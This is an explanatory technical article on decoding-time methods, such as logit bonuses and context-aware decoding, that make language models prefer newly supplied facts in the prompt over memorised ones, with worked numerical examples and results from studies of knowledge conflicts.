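# Adjusting a language model's output scores at decoding time so that newly supplied facts override memorised ones

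## What does it mean to change a model's output scores in favour of a new fact?

Adjusting a language model's output scores at decoding time is a way to make the model use a newly supplied fact instead of an older one it memorised in training. A large language model is a neural network that continues a piece of text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. While learning to predict, it picks up facts, such as the capital of Hungary or who wrote a particular novel. These memorised facts don't change after training ends, so some become outdated. Retraining is expensive, so people often put the newer fact in the prompt, the text that the model receives along with a question, and hope that the model will use it.

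Language models often use the facts supplied in a prompt, but sometimes they don't. *Trusting Your Evidence* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2023) gives an example. The prompt contained a document listing Argentina's football World Cup wins in 1978, 1986 and 2022, followed by a question about how many World Cups Argentina had won. Meta's LLaMA model still answered "Two".

After the model has scored every possible next word, this method raises the scores of words that the new text supports and lowers the scores of words that come from memory. The model itself stays unchanged. The method's intended effects and its side effects both depend on how scores become words.

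### From scores to words

Strictly speaking, a model writes tokens, the entries of a fixed vocabulary made up of common words, pieces of rarer words and punctuation marks. A name like "Dawkins" may take two tokens, "Daw-" and "-kins". At every step the network computes one number for each token in the vocabulary. This raw score is the token's logit. It can be any real number, negative ones included, so it is not yet a probability. The softmax function does the conversion, by taking the exponential of each logit and dividing it by the sum of all the exponentials. Writing z(a) for the logit of token a and p(a) for its probability:

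p(a) = exp(z(a)) / Σ exp(z(j)), with the sum running over every token j in the vocabulary.

The textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) illustrates this with a toy vocabulary of four words that might follow "So long and thanks for". The logits are 1.2 for "all", 0.9 for "the", 0.1 for "your" and −0.5 for "that". Softmax turns them into probabilities of 0.44, 0.33, 0.15 and 0.08.

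Decoding is the step that picks one token using these probabilities. The simplest rule is greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable token. Under any rule, the chosen token is added to the text, and the model computes new logits from the longer text. Asked who wrote *The Origin of Species*, a model will probably produce "Charles" first and then, with "Charles" in the text, "Darwin". Jurafsky and Martin point out that chat systems rarely use greedy decoding, because it produces generic and repetitive text. These systems usually draw the next token at random, in proportion to some version of the probabilities. Variety matters less for short factual answers, and Shi and colleagues used greedy decoding in their tests of conflicting facts.

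Softmax has one property on which everything else rests. Take any two tokens and divide the probability of one by the probability of the other. The sum in the denominator cancels, which leaves

p(a) / p(b) = exp(z(a) − z(b)).

The gap between two logits fixes the ratio of the two probabilities, whatever the other tokens' logits are. In the textbook example, "all" leads "the" by 0.3, which makes it about 1.35 times as probable. A lead of 0.5 gives a ratio of about 1.65, a lead of 2 gives 7.4, and a lead of 5 gives nearly 150. *From Context-Aware to Conflict-Aware* (Jiang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) works with the logarithm of this ratio, which equals the gap, so the preference between two tokens reverses where the gap crosses zero. Raising every logit by the same amount leaves the probabilities unchanged, so a bonus has an effect only if some tokens get it and their rivals don't.

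### What the model remembers and what the prompt states

A model can draw an answer from memorised knowledge or from supplied context. Memorised knowledge, which researchers usually call parametric knowledge, consists of the facts a model can recall from its weights, the numbers it learned during training. Supplied context is text in the prompt that contains a fact, such as a retrieved news article or a one-line correction.

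Researchers cannot read facts directly from a model's weights, so they need a working test for what it has memorised. *That's Deprecated! (2025)* asks the model the question with no supporting text and counts the answer as its parametric knowledge. A knowledge conflict exists when the context contradicts that answer. Whether a conflict exists therefore depends on the model, since the same sentence may contradict what one model has memorised and add a fact that another has not memorised.

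Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026), in *Memory vs. Context?*, gave 31 models prompts that stated a falsehood and then asked about it, such as "The capital of Poland is London" followed by a question about Poland's capital. Averaged over all the models, they still gave the memorised capital about 30 percent of the time. When the false statements were about who wrote particular books, the smaller models almost never gave the true author, probably because they had not memorised it. In a control test without any false statement, the GPT-2 models and the Pythia models of up to 2.8 billion parameters could not name a single one of the authors, so the false statement had no memorised answer to override.

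Fouilhé and colleagues also distinguish conflicts between context and memory, the only kind that matters here, from contradictions between documents in the same prompt and contradictions within a model's own memory, where rephrasing a question changes the answer. *Task Matters (2025)* reports that conflicts between context and memory have minimal impact on tasks that need little or no knowledge but significantly impair knowledge-intensive ones, even when the model has explicit instructions.

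When the context conflicts with what a model has memorised, the model should usually follow the context. Argentina were world champions until Spain beat them in the 2026 final, and a model trained before that match needs to take the result from its prompt. Fouilhé and colleagues, who use this example, add that a model should also resist false information planted in the prompt to mislead it. A method that always favours the context leaves the model open to such information.

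### One false fact about a novel

In-context editing means changing a model's answers by stating the new fact in the prompt. Jurafsky and Martin explain that prompting alters only the context and the network's temporary activity, not its weights. The old fact therefore remains in the model and competes with the new one every time the question comes up. The new fact lasts only as long as it stays in the prompt. MeLLo, a method from *MQuAKE* (Zhong, Wu and colleagues, 2023), gets around this by keeping its edits in a separate store and looking up the relevant one for each question.

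The same work supplies a compact description of an edit. A fact is a triple of subject, relation and object, and an edit swaps the object while the subject and the relation stay put. Bi, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Token Biaser*, use an edit that makes a good running example:

(*Misery*, author, Stephen King → Richard Dawkins)

Stephen King wrote the horror novel *Misery*. The false statement "Richard Dawkins wrote *Misery*" is useful for testing because a model can hardly have memorised it. If the model names Dawkins, a biologist, as the author, the answer must have come from the prompt.

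Suppose the prompt states that Richard Dawkins wrote *Misery* and then asks which country the book's author is a citizen of. This is a two-hop question, meaning that the answer requires chaining two facts, who wrote the book and what that person's nationality is. The edit changes the chain from Stephen King and the United States to Richard Dawkins and the United Kingdom. Zhong and colleagues built their benchmark, MQuAKE, from such questions because a model that has properly absorbed a change should also get its consequences right. If the British prime minister changes from Boris Johnson to Rishi Sunak, the answer to "Who is married to the British Prime Minister?" has to change too. The benchmark has more than 9,000 questions about invented edits, with chains of two to four facts, and another 1,868 about real changes between 2021 and 2023.

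A two-hop question can require both a new fact and a memorised one. The edit statement gives Dawkins as the author of *Misery* but not where he comes from, so the model has to supply that from memory. Decoding must therefore override the model's memory for the first hop but rely on it for the second. A method that suppressed everything memorised would have difficulty with the second hop.

### Half a logit

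Suppose the model has the edit statement in its prompt and has begun its reply with "The author of *Misery* is". The two leading candidates for the next token are "Stephen", with a logit of 18.0, and "Richard", with 17.5. (The numbers are invented.) The old name leads by 0.5, which makes it about 1.65 times as probable, so greedy decoding picks it. That choice leads to "King" as the next token, a second hop about King's citizenship, and the United States as the final answer.

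A memorised fact can outscore a new one by a small margin. In *Decoding by Contrasting Knowledge*, Bi, Wang and colleagues (2024) told a Llama 2 model in its prompt that the official language of France is English, then asked a question that depended on this fact. The model still scored "French" 0.516 logits higher than "English". They call a memorised fact that still scores higher after such a correction "stubborn knowledge".

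Now add a bonus to the logit of "Richard" before the choice.

| Bonus for "Richard" | "Richard" | "Stephen" | Ratio of "Richard" to "Stephen" | Greedy choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 17.5 | 18.0 | 0.61 | Stephen |
| 0.5 | 18.0 | 18.0 | 1.00 | tie |
| 0.6 | 18.1 | 18.0 | 1.11 | Richard |
| 2.0 | 19.5 | 18.0 | 4.48 | Richard |

Any bonus above 0.5 for "Richard" reverses the choice. "Dawkins" then becomes the natural continuation, and the model can look up a British citizen instead of an American one. A penalty of 0.6 on "Stephen" would have had the same effect, as would a bonus of 0.3 for "Richard" combined with a penalty of 0.3 on "Stephen", because only the difference between the two scores matters.

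With greedy decoding, a bonus of 0.6 makes the system choose "Richard" every time, but with sampling it only shifts the odds. Considering just these two names, the chance of "Richard" rises from about 38 percent to a little over 52 percent, so "Stephen" would still appear in almost half of all replies. To make the new name reliable under sampling, the bonus has to be much larger than the gap.

### The same bonus in the wrong place

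The bonus raises a token's score regardless of which question the model is answering. Suppose the bonus of 0.6 on "Richard", intended for an edit about a horror novel, stays on for the entire reply, and the user has also asked who composed *The Blue Danube*. The right answer is Johann Strauss, but Richard Strauss was also a famous composer. If "Johann" leads "Richard" by 0.4 at that step, the model would have answered correctly without the bonus. With the bonus, "Richard" leads by 0.2, and the reply credits the waltz to the wrong composer.

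Tokens make this worse because they don't always line up with whole names. OpenAI's programming interface lets users set a fixed bonus or penalty for chosen tokens on some of its models, but its help page warns that biasing part of a word can affect other words containing the same token. A bonus on "Daw-" could help "Dawson" as well as "Dawkins". A penalty on "King" meant for Stephen King would also affect Martin Luther King. If a model's vocabulary split "Kingdom" into "King-" and "-dom", the penalty would also lower the score of the correct answer to the running example. OpenAI also suggests using a smaller value if the model starts repeating the favoured word too often.

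These accidents come from a bonus on one or two tokens. Adjusting the whole vocabulary at every step has far more chances to go wrong, because most steps in a reply have nothing to do with the edited fact. Bi and colleagues argue that only "Richard" and "Dawkins" need attention in the sentence "The author Richard Dawkins wrote *Misery*". Shifting the scores of "The" or "author" cannot make the reply more up to date, and it may break the logic of the statement. Changing an article is usually harmless, but changing a "not" or "because" in the middle of a chain of reasoning could make the answer wrong. The top token's lead at such ordinary words can be as narrow as that of "Stephen" over "Richard".

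Methods differ in how many tokens' scores they change. Contrastive decoding runs the same model on the same question twice, once with the supplied context (the context pass) and once without it (the memory pass). It then subtracts a fraction of the memory pass's logits from the context pass's logits, which favours tokens that score higher because of the new text. Entity biasing adds a bonus only to tokens that match names in the new fact, and normally penalises tokens that match names in the old one.

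Both methods need access to the logits. Anyone who runs a model on their own hardware has it, but users of a hosted service depend on what the provider exposes. A setting such as OpenAI's `logit_bias` is enough to add a fixed bonus to a known token. Subtracting one pass's scores from the other's requires reading both sets of scores at every step, before the next token is chosen.

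## Why can a memorised fact survive a correction in the prompt?

A correction in the prompt raises the score of the new answer, but the old answer remains a candidate. Bi and colleagues, who coined the term "stubborn knowledge" in *Decoding by Contrasting Knowledge*, measured how far each score moves. They asked Llama-2-7B-chat, a seven-billion-parameter model, each question once on its own and once with an edit statement. Each time, they recorded the logit (score) of the first token of the old answer and of the new one, along with each token's rank in the whole vocabulary.

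Stating the edit usually raised the new answer's logit steeply, while the old answer's logit changed little or fell somewhat. In most cases the new answer then had the higher logit. Bi and colleagues published four cases in full, two successes followed by two failures. The table's last column gives the old answer's logit minus the new one's.

| Edit stated in the prompt | Old answer: logit (rank) | New answer: logit (rank) | Lead of the old answer |
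|---|---|---|---|
| The official language of the United Kingdom is Italian | English: 20.219 → 19.875 (1 → 2) | Italian: 10.461 → 20.179 (25 → 1) | 9.758 → −0.304 |
| Marc Cherry is a citizen of Bulgaria | United States: 16.641 → 12.211 (1 → 4) | Bulgaria: 5.586 → 18.500 (186 → 1) | 11.055 → −6.289 |
| London is located in the continent of Australia | Europe: 27.391 → 22.730 (1 → 1) | Australia: 13.734 → 18.094 (12 → 3) | 13.657 → 4.636 |
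| The official language of France is English | French: 19.266 → 17.578 (1 → 1) | English: 12.211 → 17.062 (4 → 2) | 7.055 → 0.516 |

The lead is the safest number to compare, because probabilities depend only on the gaps between logits. If the logit for "Europe" falls from 27.4 to 22.7 between two prompts, "Europe" has not necessarily become less probable.

Bi and colleagues say that when an edit fails, the memorised answer typically leads the new one by an extremely small margin. "French" fits this description, since it was about 1.7 times as probable as "English" after the edit, but "Europe" was still about 100 times as probable as "Australia". Adding 0.6 to the new answer's score would put "English" ahead, but "Australia" would need more than 4.6, and a bonus that large could easily disrupt the choice of other words. Four examples are too few to show which kind of failure is more common.

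On their account, an edit can fail because the model is too confident in the old fact or not confident enough in the new one. The two failed edits in the table seem to show one case of each. "Europe" began with the largest lead, and it stayed ahead even though the edit closed 9.0 logits of that lead, nearly as much as the edit that put "Italian" in front. "French" began with the smallest lead but also stayed ahead, because its edit closed only 6.5 logits.

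None of the four questions mentions the subject of its edit. The London edit, for instance, came with a question about the continent where the band Blur originated, so the model had to connect Blur with London before it could use the statement. Some memorised facts may also seem to survive a correction because the model fails to make that connection.

Researchers have also studied the conflict between context and memory inside the network. Attention heads carry information from earlier in the text to the current position, while feed-forward layers supply much of what the model has memorised. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026) reviews work suggesting that the model gives the memorised answer when the heads fail to preserve the copied fact or when the feed-forward layers overwrite it. Fouilhé and colleagues decoded the two competing answers layer by layer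 and found that they separate clearly only in the second half of the network. They also cite evidence that the same head can favour the context in one prompt and memory in another, even when the conflict changes only slightly. This makes it hard to fix the problem by switching off particular heads, whereas changing the final logits doesn't require finding the part responsible.

### Do larger models hold on harder?

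Bi and colleagues argue that larger models retain more stubborn knowledge. They base this on two Llama 2 chat models, tested on multi-hop questions from MQuAKE and two test sets derived from it. With the relevant edit in the prompt, the 7-billion-parameter model averaged about 86 percent across the three sets (85.4, 85.1 and 88.9), while the 13-billion-parameter model averaged 61 percent (63.8, 64.1 and 55.2).

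Other results in the same paper make size a doubtful explanation. Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct are about as large as the smaller Llama 2 model, yet they scored only 31.6 and 34.1 percent on the main set. Bi and colleagues suggest that more refined training may have made Llama 3 more confident in its facts. They did not test this, but if it is right, training matters more than size. The gap between the two Llama 2 models also shrank to 1.3 points (20.7 against 19.4 percent) when the prompting method had to find the right edit in a store of all the edits.

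A wrong final answer may come from faulty reasoning rather than from the memorised fact. *Decoupling Reasoning and Knowledge Injection for In-Context Knowledge Editing* (2025) reports that models reason well through multi-hop questions from memory, but that adding a new fact to the prompt often disrupts their reasoning. If the 13-billion-parameter model accepted the edit and then made a mistake at the next step, its answer would still count as a failure on the test.

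Comparisons within a single family of models are more informative. In *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering*, Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues (2021) trained four sizes of Google's T5 model, from 60 million to 11 billion parameters, to answer questions from documents, then replaced the answers in those documents with different ones. For questions whose answers had appeared in training, they counted the responses that gave either the original or the replacement answer. The original answer's share of these responses rose from under 15 percent in the smallest model to at least 50 percent in the largest.

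Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Adaptive Chameleon or Stubborn Sloth*, found the same tendency in Llama 2 and Vicuna, but only with documents made by crudely swapping one name for another. With fluent contradicting passages about well-defined entities, the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 kept its old answer 2.6 percent of the time and the 70-billion-parameter version 3.0 percent. Xie and colleagues suspect that larger models are better at noticing incoherent text. If so, some of their apparent stubbornness is a reasonable response to a bad document.

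Larger models give memorised answers more often on average, but neither size nor further training reliably predicts how a given model will behave. Across the 31 models that Fouilhé and colleagues tested, the rank correlation between size and the frequency of memorised answers was +0.53, where +1 would mean that memorised answers always became more common with size. The average within a family ranged from +0.20 for GPT-2 to +0.85 for the Qwen3 base models. Part of the trend arises because larger models also know more facts. Compared with their base versions, the post-trained Qwen3 models gave memorised answers about 13 percentage points less often, while the instruction-tuned Ministral-3 models gave them 21 points more often.

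### Why the reported rates differ so much

Many of these studies use the memorisation ratio, the number of old answers divided by the number of old and new answers together:

memorisation ratio = old / (old + new).

If a model gives the old answer to 20 questions out of 100, the new answer to 60 and other answers to the remaining 20, the ratio is 20/(20 + 60), or 25 percent. The ratio leaves out the 20 other answers, even though Longpre and colleagues found such answers to be common. *Context versus Prior Knowledge in Language Models* (2024) points out that a low ratio can also mean the model never learned the original answer.

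Longpre and colleagues created conflicts by replacing every mention of the answer in a document with another name. For example, a passage about the United States declaring war on Germany in 1917 became one about declaring war on Taiwan. A T5 model trained on the Natural Questions dataset had a memorisation ratio of 29.5 percent on its own training questions. On new questions, the ratio was 27.1 percent if the answers had appeared in training, but only 1.5 percent if they had not. Models trained with less relevant documents later relied more on memory, presumably because they had learned that the document often didn't contain the answer.

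Replacing a name in a passage can leave clues to the original answer. In an example from Xie and colleagues, the altered text called London the capital of the USA but still placed the Washington Monument there, and ChatGPT answered "Washington D.C." The researchers therefore had ChatGPT write a coherent passage from scratch to support each false answer. They also discarded questions on which a model changed its answer even when given a passage that supported its first answer, since it evidently had not memorised that answer reliably. Each of the eight models then chose between the old answer, the new answer and "uncertain".

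When all the evidence was fluent and contradicted memory, the ratio ranged from 1.7 to 15.8 percent on PopQA, a set of questions about named entities, and from 2.6 to 44.9 percent on StrategyQA, a set of true-or-false questions that take several steps to answer. Fouilhé and colleagues saw a similar effect of fluency when they replaced a one-sentence falsehood with a coherent passage of about 120 tokens. All 31 models followed the context more often, by a median of 19 percentage points.

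A model relies even less on a memorised fact when more passages support the correction. *Rich Knowledge Sources Bring Complex Knowledge Conflicts* (2022) used swapped names, as Longpre and colleagues had, but with a model trained to read many passages at once. The model's memorisation ratio stayed below 3.6 percent on Natural Questions and 8.5 percent on another dataset, TriviaQA.

A model is more likely to keep a memorised answer when one passage in the prompt supports it, even if another contradicts it. In Xie and colleagues' tests on PopQA, GPT-4 kept its memorised answer 8.9 percent of the time when both passages contradicted it and 65.4 percent when one of the two agreed with it. The order of the passages also affected some models. Llama-2-7B kept its memorised answer 33.3 percent of the time when the agreeing passage came first and 82.8 percent when the contradicting passage came first.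 A retrieval system can easily create this conflict by returning both an outdated article and a new one.

Whether a model repeats a memorised fact can depend on how the prompt is worded. When Fouilhé and colleagues gave Qwen3-14B a false statement about a country's capital, it answered with the memorised capital 0 percent of the time in a plain question-and-answer format, but 95 percent of the time when the text to be completed began "Of course, the capital of". They used raw text without the formatting that chat models normally receive, so chat users may see smaller differences. Still, a rate measured with one wording is weak evidence of how a model behaves in general.

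Jeripity Venkata tries to organise these findings by separating three situations. When the model is given a single document, the quality of the document matters most. When the document competes with an answer the model has already given, or with another document, the strength of the memorised fact matters most. When the instructions specify which source to use, they matter more than either factor. The scheme fits much of the evidence but does not cover the effect of wording.

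The paper illustrates the disagreement by stating that models kept to memory about 47 percent of the time in Longpre and colleagues' study but followed the context about 96 percent of the time in Xie and colleagues'. Longpre and colleagues give no such overall figure in their main text, and their ratios range from 1.5 percent to at least 50 percent depending on the model and the questions. Xie and colleagues used eight models and two test sets, and the 96 percent matches their result for ChatGPT on one of those sets, PopQA.

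### Models of 2025 and 2026

More recent models err more often by following the prompt too readily than by keeping a memorised answer, at least when the prompt contains one clear statement and nothing that supports the old answer. Jeripity Venkata placed a contradicting sentence before each of 450 PopQA questions. Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave the sentence's answer 99.1 percent of the time, GPT-5.5 98.4 percent and Gemini 2.5 Flash 97.6 percent. Llama 4 Maverick was more resistant, giving the sentence's answer on 72 percent of the questions about the best-known subjects.

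These rates overstate how often the models abandoned a memorised fact, because without any added sentence they answered only 40 to 62 percent of the questions correctly. Another of Jeripity Venkata's tests separates out the questions that each model had answered correctly unaided. The prompt restated the model's earlier answer and then contradicted it. GPT-5.5 still switched 98.2 percent of the time, Gemini 96.2 percent and Claude 93.2 percent, against 77.5 percent for DeepSeek V3 and 56.6 percent for Llama. For the first three, a decoding method that favours the context would have few failures of this kind to correct.

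The models again resisted correction when their earlier answer appeared in the conversation as their own previous turn and the user then said that a new source disagreed. GPT-5.5 followed the new source on 94.6 percent of questions about obscure subjects but only 71.0 percent of those about well-known ones. Claude's figures were almost the same. (In the paper's discussion, the 94.6 percent is given for well-known facts, but in its results table it is for obscure ones.) A model may therefore be less likely to accept a correction in the middle of a long conversation than one in a fresh prompt.

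*Task Matters* found that GPT-5.2 often abandoned its memorised answer when a passage plausibly contradicted it, even though the prompt instructed the model to ignore the passage and answer from its own belief. The test counted the model's original answer as correct. GPT-5.2 gave that answer 89.2 percent of the time when the passage agreed with it, 33.7 percent when the passage plausibly contradicted it, and 71.8 percent when the contradiction was implausible. The fall in accuracy is therefore not evidence that the model's memorised facts resist correction. The plausible passages came from collections in which a question can have more than one acceptable answer, so switching did not always mean accepting a falsehood, although it did go against the instructions.

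*Task Matters* also tested the reverse instruction, telling GPT-5.2 to rely only on the passage. The model's accuracy was about 31 points lower with passages that implausibly contradicted its memory than with passages that matched it. The paper calls this the largest such gap among the six models, but its detailed results show larger ones for both Qwen2.5 models, including about 46 points for the 14-billion-parameter version. Whichever source the instructions favour, the other still affects GPT-5.2's answers.

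In Jeripity Venkata's version of this test, newer commercial models were much better at ignoring a document. When instructed to use their own knowledge, GPT-5.5 followed the contradicting sentence 6.1 percent of the time and Claude 7.6 percent, while DeepSeek followed it 70.8 percent. The test was also easier, because the prompt warned that the document might contain errors and the false answers were randomly chosen names rather than plausible alternatives.

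Small models are also easily misled by text in the prompt. *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context* (2026) reports tests in which three small open models from the Qwen, Phi and Llama families were given misleading passages. Of 2,350 answers, 59.6 percent repeated the false name planted in the passage, 36.2 percent were wrong in some other way and 4.3 percent gave the correct answer from memory. The models probably hadn't memorised the answers to some of the questions, so the last figure may understate how often they keep to a memorised fact when a passage contradicts it.

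Memory can also affect how well a model reads a document, even when it doesn't supply the answer. *MemoReason* (2026) compared tasks based on documents about real entities with matching tasks about invented ones. When a model passed only one version of a task, it was more often the version about real entities. *MemoReason* attributes this to familiarity with the entities and does not treat it as proof that the models copied memorised answers.

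All these rates record which answer a model chose. *Choosing a Side is not Enough* (2026) also checks whether the model mentions, in its answer or its reasoning, that the prompt contradicts what it has memorised. A user who sees that warning can check the fact, whichever answer the model gives.

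## How does comparing output with and without the context bring out the new fact?

A correction in the prompt usually changes the scores a lot even when it fails to change the answer, as with "French" and "English". The scores after the correction show only which answer is ahead, but comparing them with the scores before it shows how much the correction favoured the new answer. *Trusting Your Evidence* (Shi et al.) proposes context-aware decoding (CAD), which measures this change and adds a further multiple of it to the scores.

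### Deriving the formula

CAD is a form of contrastive decoding, so it uses a context pass and a memory pass at every step. They give each possible next token y the probabilities p_ctx(y) and p_mem(y). Dividing the first by the second shows what the context has done to that token:

ratio(y) = p_ctx(y) / p_mem(y)

A ratio of 8 means that the context made the token eight times as probable, and a ratio of 0.5 means that it halved the token's chances. The ratio alone would be a poor guide to what to write, because a token can go from one in a billion to one in a million and still be absurd. CAD therefore starts from the context pass's own probability and multiplies it by the ratio raised to a power α, the contrast strength:

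score(y) = p_ctx(y) × [p_ctx(y) / p_mem(y)]^α

With α = 0, the second factor is 1, which gives ordinary decoding. With α = 1, it equals the ratio, and with α = 0.5, it equals the ratio's square root.

Taking logarithms turns the products into sums:

log score(y) = (1 + α) × log p_ctx(y) − α × log p_mem(y)

A token's log-probability is its logit minus a constant that is the same for every token in the pass, and such a constant has no effect on the final probabilities. Logits can therefore replace the log-probabilities, and one more softmax makes the results sum to 1:

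p_CAD(y) = softmax[(1 + α) × z_ctx(y) − α × z_mem(y)]

Here z_ctx and z_mem are the logits from the passes with and without the context. Their weights, 1 + α and −α, add up to 1, so if the context doesn't affect the prediction of the next token, both passes produce the same logits and the formula leaves them unchanged for any α.

The logarithm of the ratio has a name in information theory, pointwise mutual information. It compares how often two things occur together with how often they would do so if they were unrelated. In this case the two things are the context c and the next token y, with the question and the reply so far held fixed:

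PMI(y, c) = log [p(y | c) / p(y)] = log [p(y, c) / (p(y) × p(c))]

The value is zero if the context and the token are independent, positive if the context makes the token more likely, and negative if it makes the token less likely. The right-hand side is symmetric, so the value also measures how strongly the token indicates that the context was present. A reply beginning with "Three" is good evidence that the prompt contained a document listing three World Cup wins, whereas the model would have written "Two" even without the document. CAD favours tokens that are both plausible given the document and good evidence that the document was in the prompt.

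### Counting Argentina's World Cups

*Trusting Your Evidence* gives an example in which LLaMA outputs "Two" even though its context describes three Argentine victories. The arithmetic below applies invented logits to this example, and the percentages cover only the three tokens shown.

| Next token | Context pass | Memory pass | CAD score, α = 0 | CAD score, α = 0.5 | CAD score, α = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
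| Two | 15.0 | 16.0 | 15.0 (63%) | 14.5 (35%) | 14.0 (14%) |
| Three | 14.4 | 13.0 | 14.4 (34%) | 15.1 (64%) | 15.8 (85%) |
| One | 12.0 | 13.5 | 12.0 (3%) | 11.25 (1%) | 10.5 (under 1%) |

The score of "Three" at α = 0.5 is 1.5 × 14.4 − 0.5 × 13.0 = 15.1. Greedy decoding answers "Two" at α = 0 and "Three" at the other two strengths. "Three" trails "Two" by 3.0 logits in the memory pass and by 0.6 in the context pass, so the document narrows the gap by 2.4 logits. CAD adds α times that change to the context-pass difference, so "Three" leads "Two" by −0.6 + 2.4α. The answer therefore changes to "Three" once α passes 0.25.

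The same calculation can be applied to the logits that Bi and colleagues measured for their two failed edits. An α of only 0.08 would bring "English" level with "French". "Australia" would need an α of about 0.51 to equal "Europe", so 0.5 would be slightly too low, while 1 would put "Australia" 4.4 logits ahead. This compares only the two answers, and "Australia" ranked third, so another token might still score higher. A fixed bonus large enough to correct the same edit would apply at every step of the reply, whereas CAD makes an adjustment of that size only where the scores with and without the context differ greatly.

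### After the first token

In Jiang and colleagues' definitions, the memory pass omits the supplied context but includes the same partial reply as the context pass. Each time CAD chooses a token, it adds that token to both passes.

Suppose an edit makes Richard Dawkins the author of *Misery*, and the reply so far is "The author of *Misery* is". Only the context pass includes the edit, so the two passes differ sharply and CAD can lift "Richard" above "Stephen". At the next step both passes continue from "The author of *Misery* is Richard", which rules out "Stephen King". If the memory pass also gives "Dawkins" a high probability, the ratio between the passes is close to 1 and CAD hardly changes the word's score. The contrast shrinks, but it need not vanish at once. King published several novels as Richard Bachman, so the memory pass might well favour "Bachman" here, and CAD would then raise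 "Dawkins" as well.

This sharing helps with two-hop questions, which need one new fact and one memorised fact. Once the reply reads "The author of *Misery* is Richard Dawkins, who is a citizen of", both passes can use what the model has memorised about Dawkins. Both favour the United Kingdom, so the subtraction doesn't change that answer. Sharing doesn't help a model that has to give the country without first writing the author's name, because its memory pass still starts from King and its context pass has to make both hops before producing its first token.

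The first token of a name therefore largely determines the rest. If the model picks "Stephen", both passes continue to "King" and the contrast fades in the same way, even though the name is wrong. The contrast returns when the reply reaches another fact that only the document contains. For instance, a model trained before the 2022 tournament is unlikely to supply the last year from memory after "Three, in 1978, 1986 and".

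### Earlier versions of the subtraction

Several methods had already combined two sets of predictions in this way, for other purposes. *Coherence boosting* (Whitammer, Wang and Jojic, 2021) introduced the one closest to CAD, which is designed to make models use distant parts of a text. It compares a model's predictions from the full text with its predictions from only the last part. In one example, a speaker introduces herself as Natasha, is asked for her name again and replies "My name is". With the whole conversation, the model gave "Alex" a probability of 1.9 percent and "Natasha" 1.7 percent. With only the end of it, "Natasha" fell to 0.0042 percent. Raising the first distribution to the power 1.5 and the second to the power −0.5, then multiplying them, gave "Natasha" 20.5 percent and "Alex" 2.2 percent. CAD uses the same exponents when α = 0.5.

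*DExperts* (Liu, Sap and colleagues, 2021) subtracted the logits of a different model to make GPT-2's text less offensive. The method trains one small model on toxic comments and another on harmless ones, then adds the difference between their logits (harmless minus toxic) to GPT-2's. A simpler version uses only the toxic model, and its formula is (1 + α) times GPT-2's logits minus α times the toxic model's. The share of prompts that led to toxic text at least once in 25 attempts fell from 52 to 19 percent with the simpler version, and to between 12 and 13 percent with both extra models.

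The name "contrastive decoding" comes from Li, Holtzman and colleagues' *Contrastive Decoding* (2022), which subtracted the log-probabilities of a small "amateur" model from those of a large "expert". Li and colleagues reasoned that repetition and incoherence are worse in small models, so the difference should favour good text. Their score used only the ratio of the two models' probabilities, without CAD's extra factor, and it could favour absurd tokens. In a passage about Barack Obama's birth, the token "NetMessage" had the highest ratio, although the expert gave it a probability of only 3 in a billion. They therefore added a plausibility filter, which discards every token less than a tenth as probable as the expert's top choice. CAD's formula offers some protection against such tokens because it also multiplies the ratio by the token's probability with the context, but that protection weakens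 as α grows.

Image generation uses the same formula as CAD. Ho and Salimans (2022), in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*, worked with diffusion models, which make a picture by removing noise step by step. Their method estimates the noise twice, once with a label such as a breed of dog and once without, and combines the estimates as (1 + w) × labelled − w × unlabelled. A larger w makes the pictures match their labels better but vary less. Sanchez, Fan and colleagues (2023), in *Stay on topic with Classifier-Free Guidance*, carried the method over to language models, with a strength γ equal to 1 + α. They dropped almost the whole prompt from the second pass, including the question. They noted that two passes nearly double the computation, as they do in CAD.

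Pointwise mutual information had also served as a decoding score before CAD. *Mutual Information Alleviates Hallucinations in Abstractive Summarization* (2022) used it to keep summaries close to their source, but applied it only at steps where the model was uncertain. CAD added a test on prompts that contradict what a model has memorised.

### The 2023 experiments

Shi and colleagues used two datasets in which the context conflicts with memorised facts. One, NQ-Swap, applies the name-swapping method of Longpre and colleagues to Natural Questions, a collection of real Google searches paired with Wikipedia passages. The method replaces the answer in each passage with a random one of the same type, so the guardian of the gates of heaven might change from Saint Peter to the fashion designer Mary Quant. The correct response is whatever the altered passage states. People who checked a sample of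 such swaps for Longpre and colleagues picked out the intended answer in 82 percent of the altered passages, against 91 percent of the originals. Even a model that always followed the passage would therefore score below 100 percent.

MemoTrap tests memorised wording rather than memorised facts. A typical prompt asks for a quote that ends in "early" and then supplies "Better late than". Shi and colleagues treated the instruction as the context, so the memory pass received only the unfinished proverb, for which "never" is the obvious ending. The set has 936 examples. It was one of 11 winners in a contest that McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues ran to find tasks on which larger models do worse (*Inverse Scaling*, 2023).

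The experiments on conflicts used α = 1. The table gives exact-match percentages under ordinary decoding and then under CAD, for the largest model in each of the four families. The last column is for the original passages, before any swap.

| Model | NQ-Swap | MemoTrap | Unaltered Natural Questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA, 30 billion parameters | 9.6 → 37.7 | 25.8 → 50.6 | 23.8 → 34.0 |
| GPT-Neo, 20 billion | 16.1 → 36.8 | 37.1 → 57.3 | 22.8 → 32.1 |
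| OPT, 30 billion | 14.7 → 29.0 | 28.4 → 41.0 | 29.4 → 35.5 |
| FLAN-T5, 11 billion | 73.0 → 77.1 | 82.0 → 88.7 | 85.5 → 82.5 |

CAD nearly quadrupled LLaMA's score on NQ-Swap, although the model still missed more than 60 percent of the answers. The last column suggests that memorised answers were only part of the problem. When the passages were unaltered, LLaMA found the answer less than a quarter of the time, and CAD raised that score by 10 points too, even though these passages contained no swapped answers. Some of the improvement on NQ-Swap probably came from better use of the passage in general.

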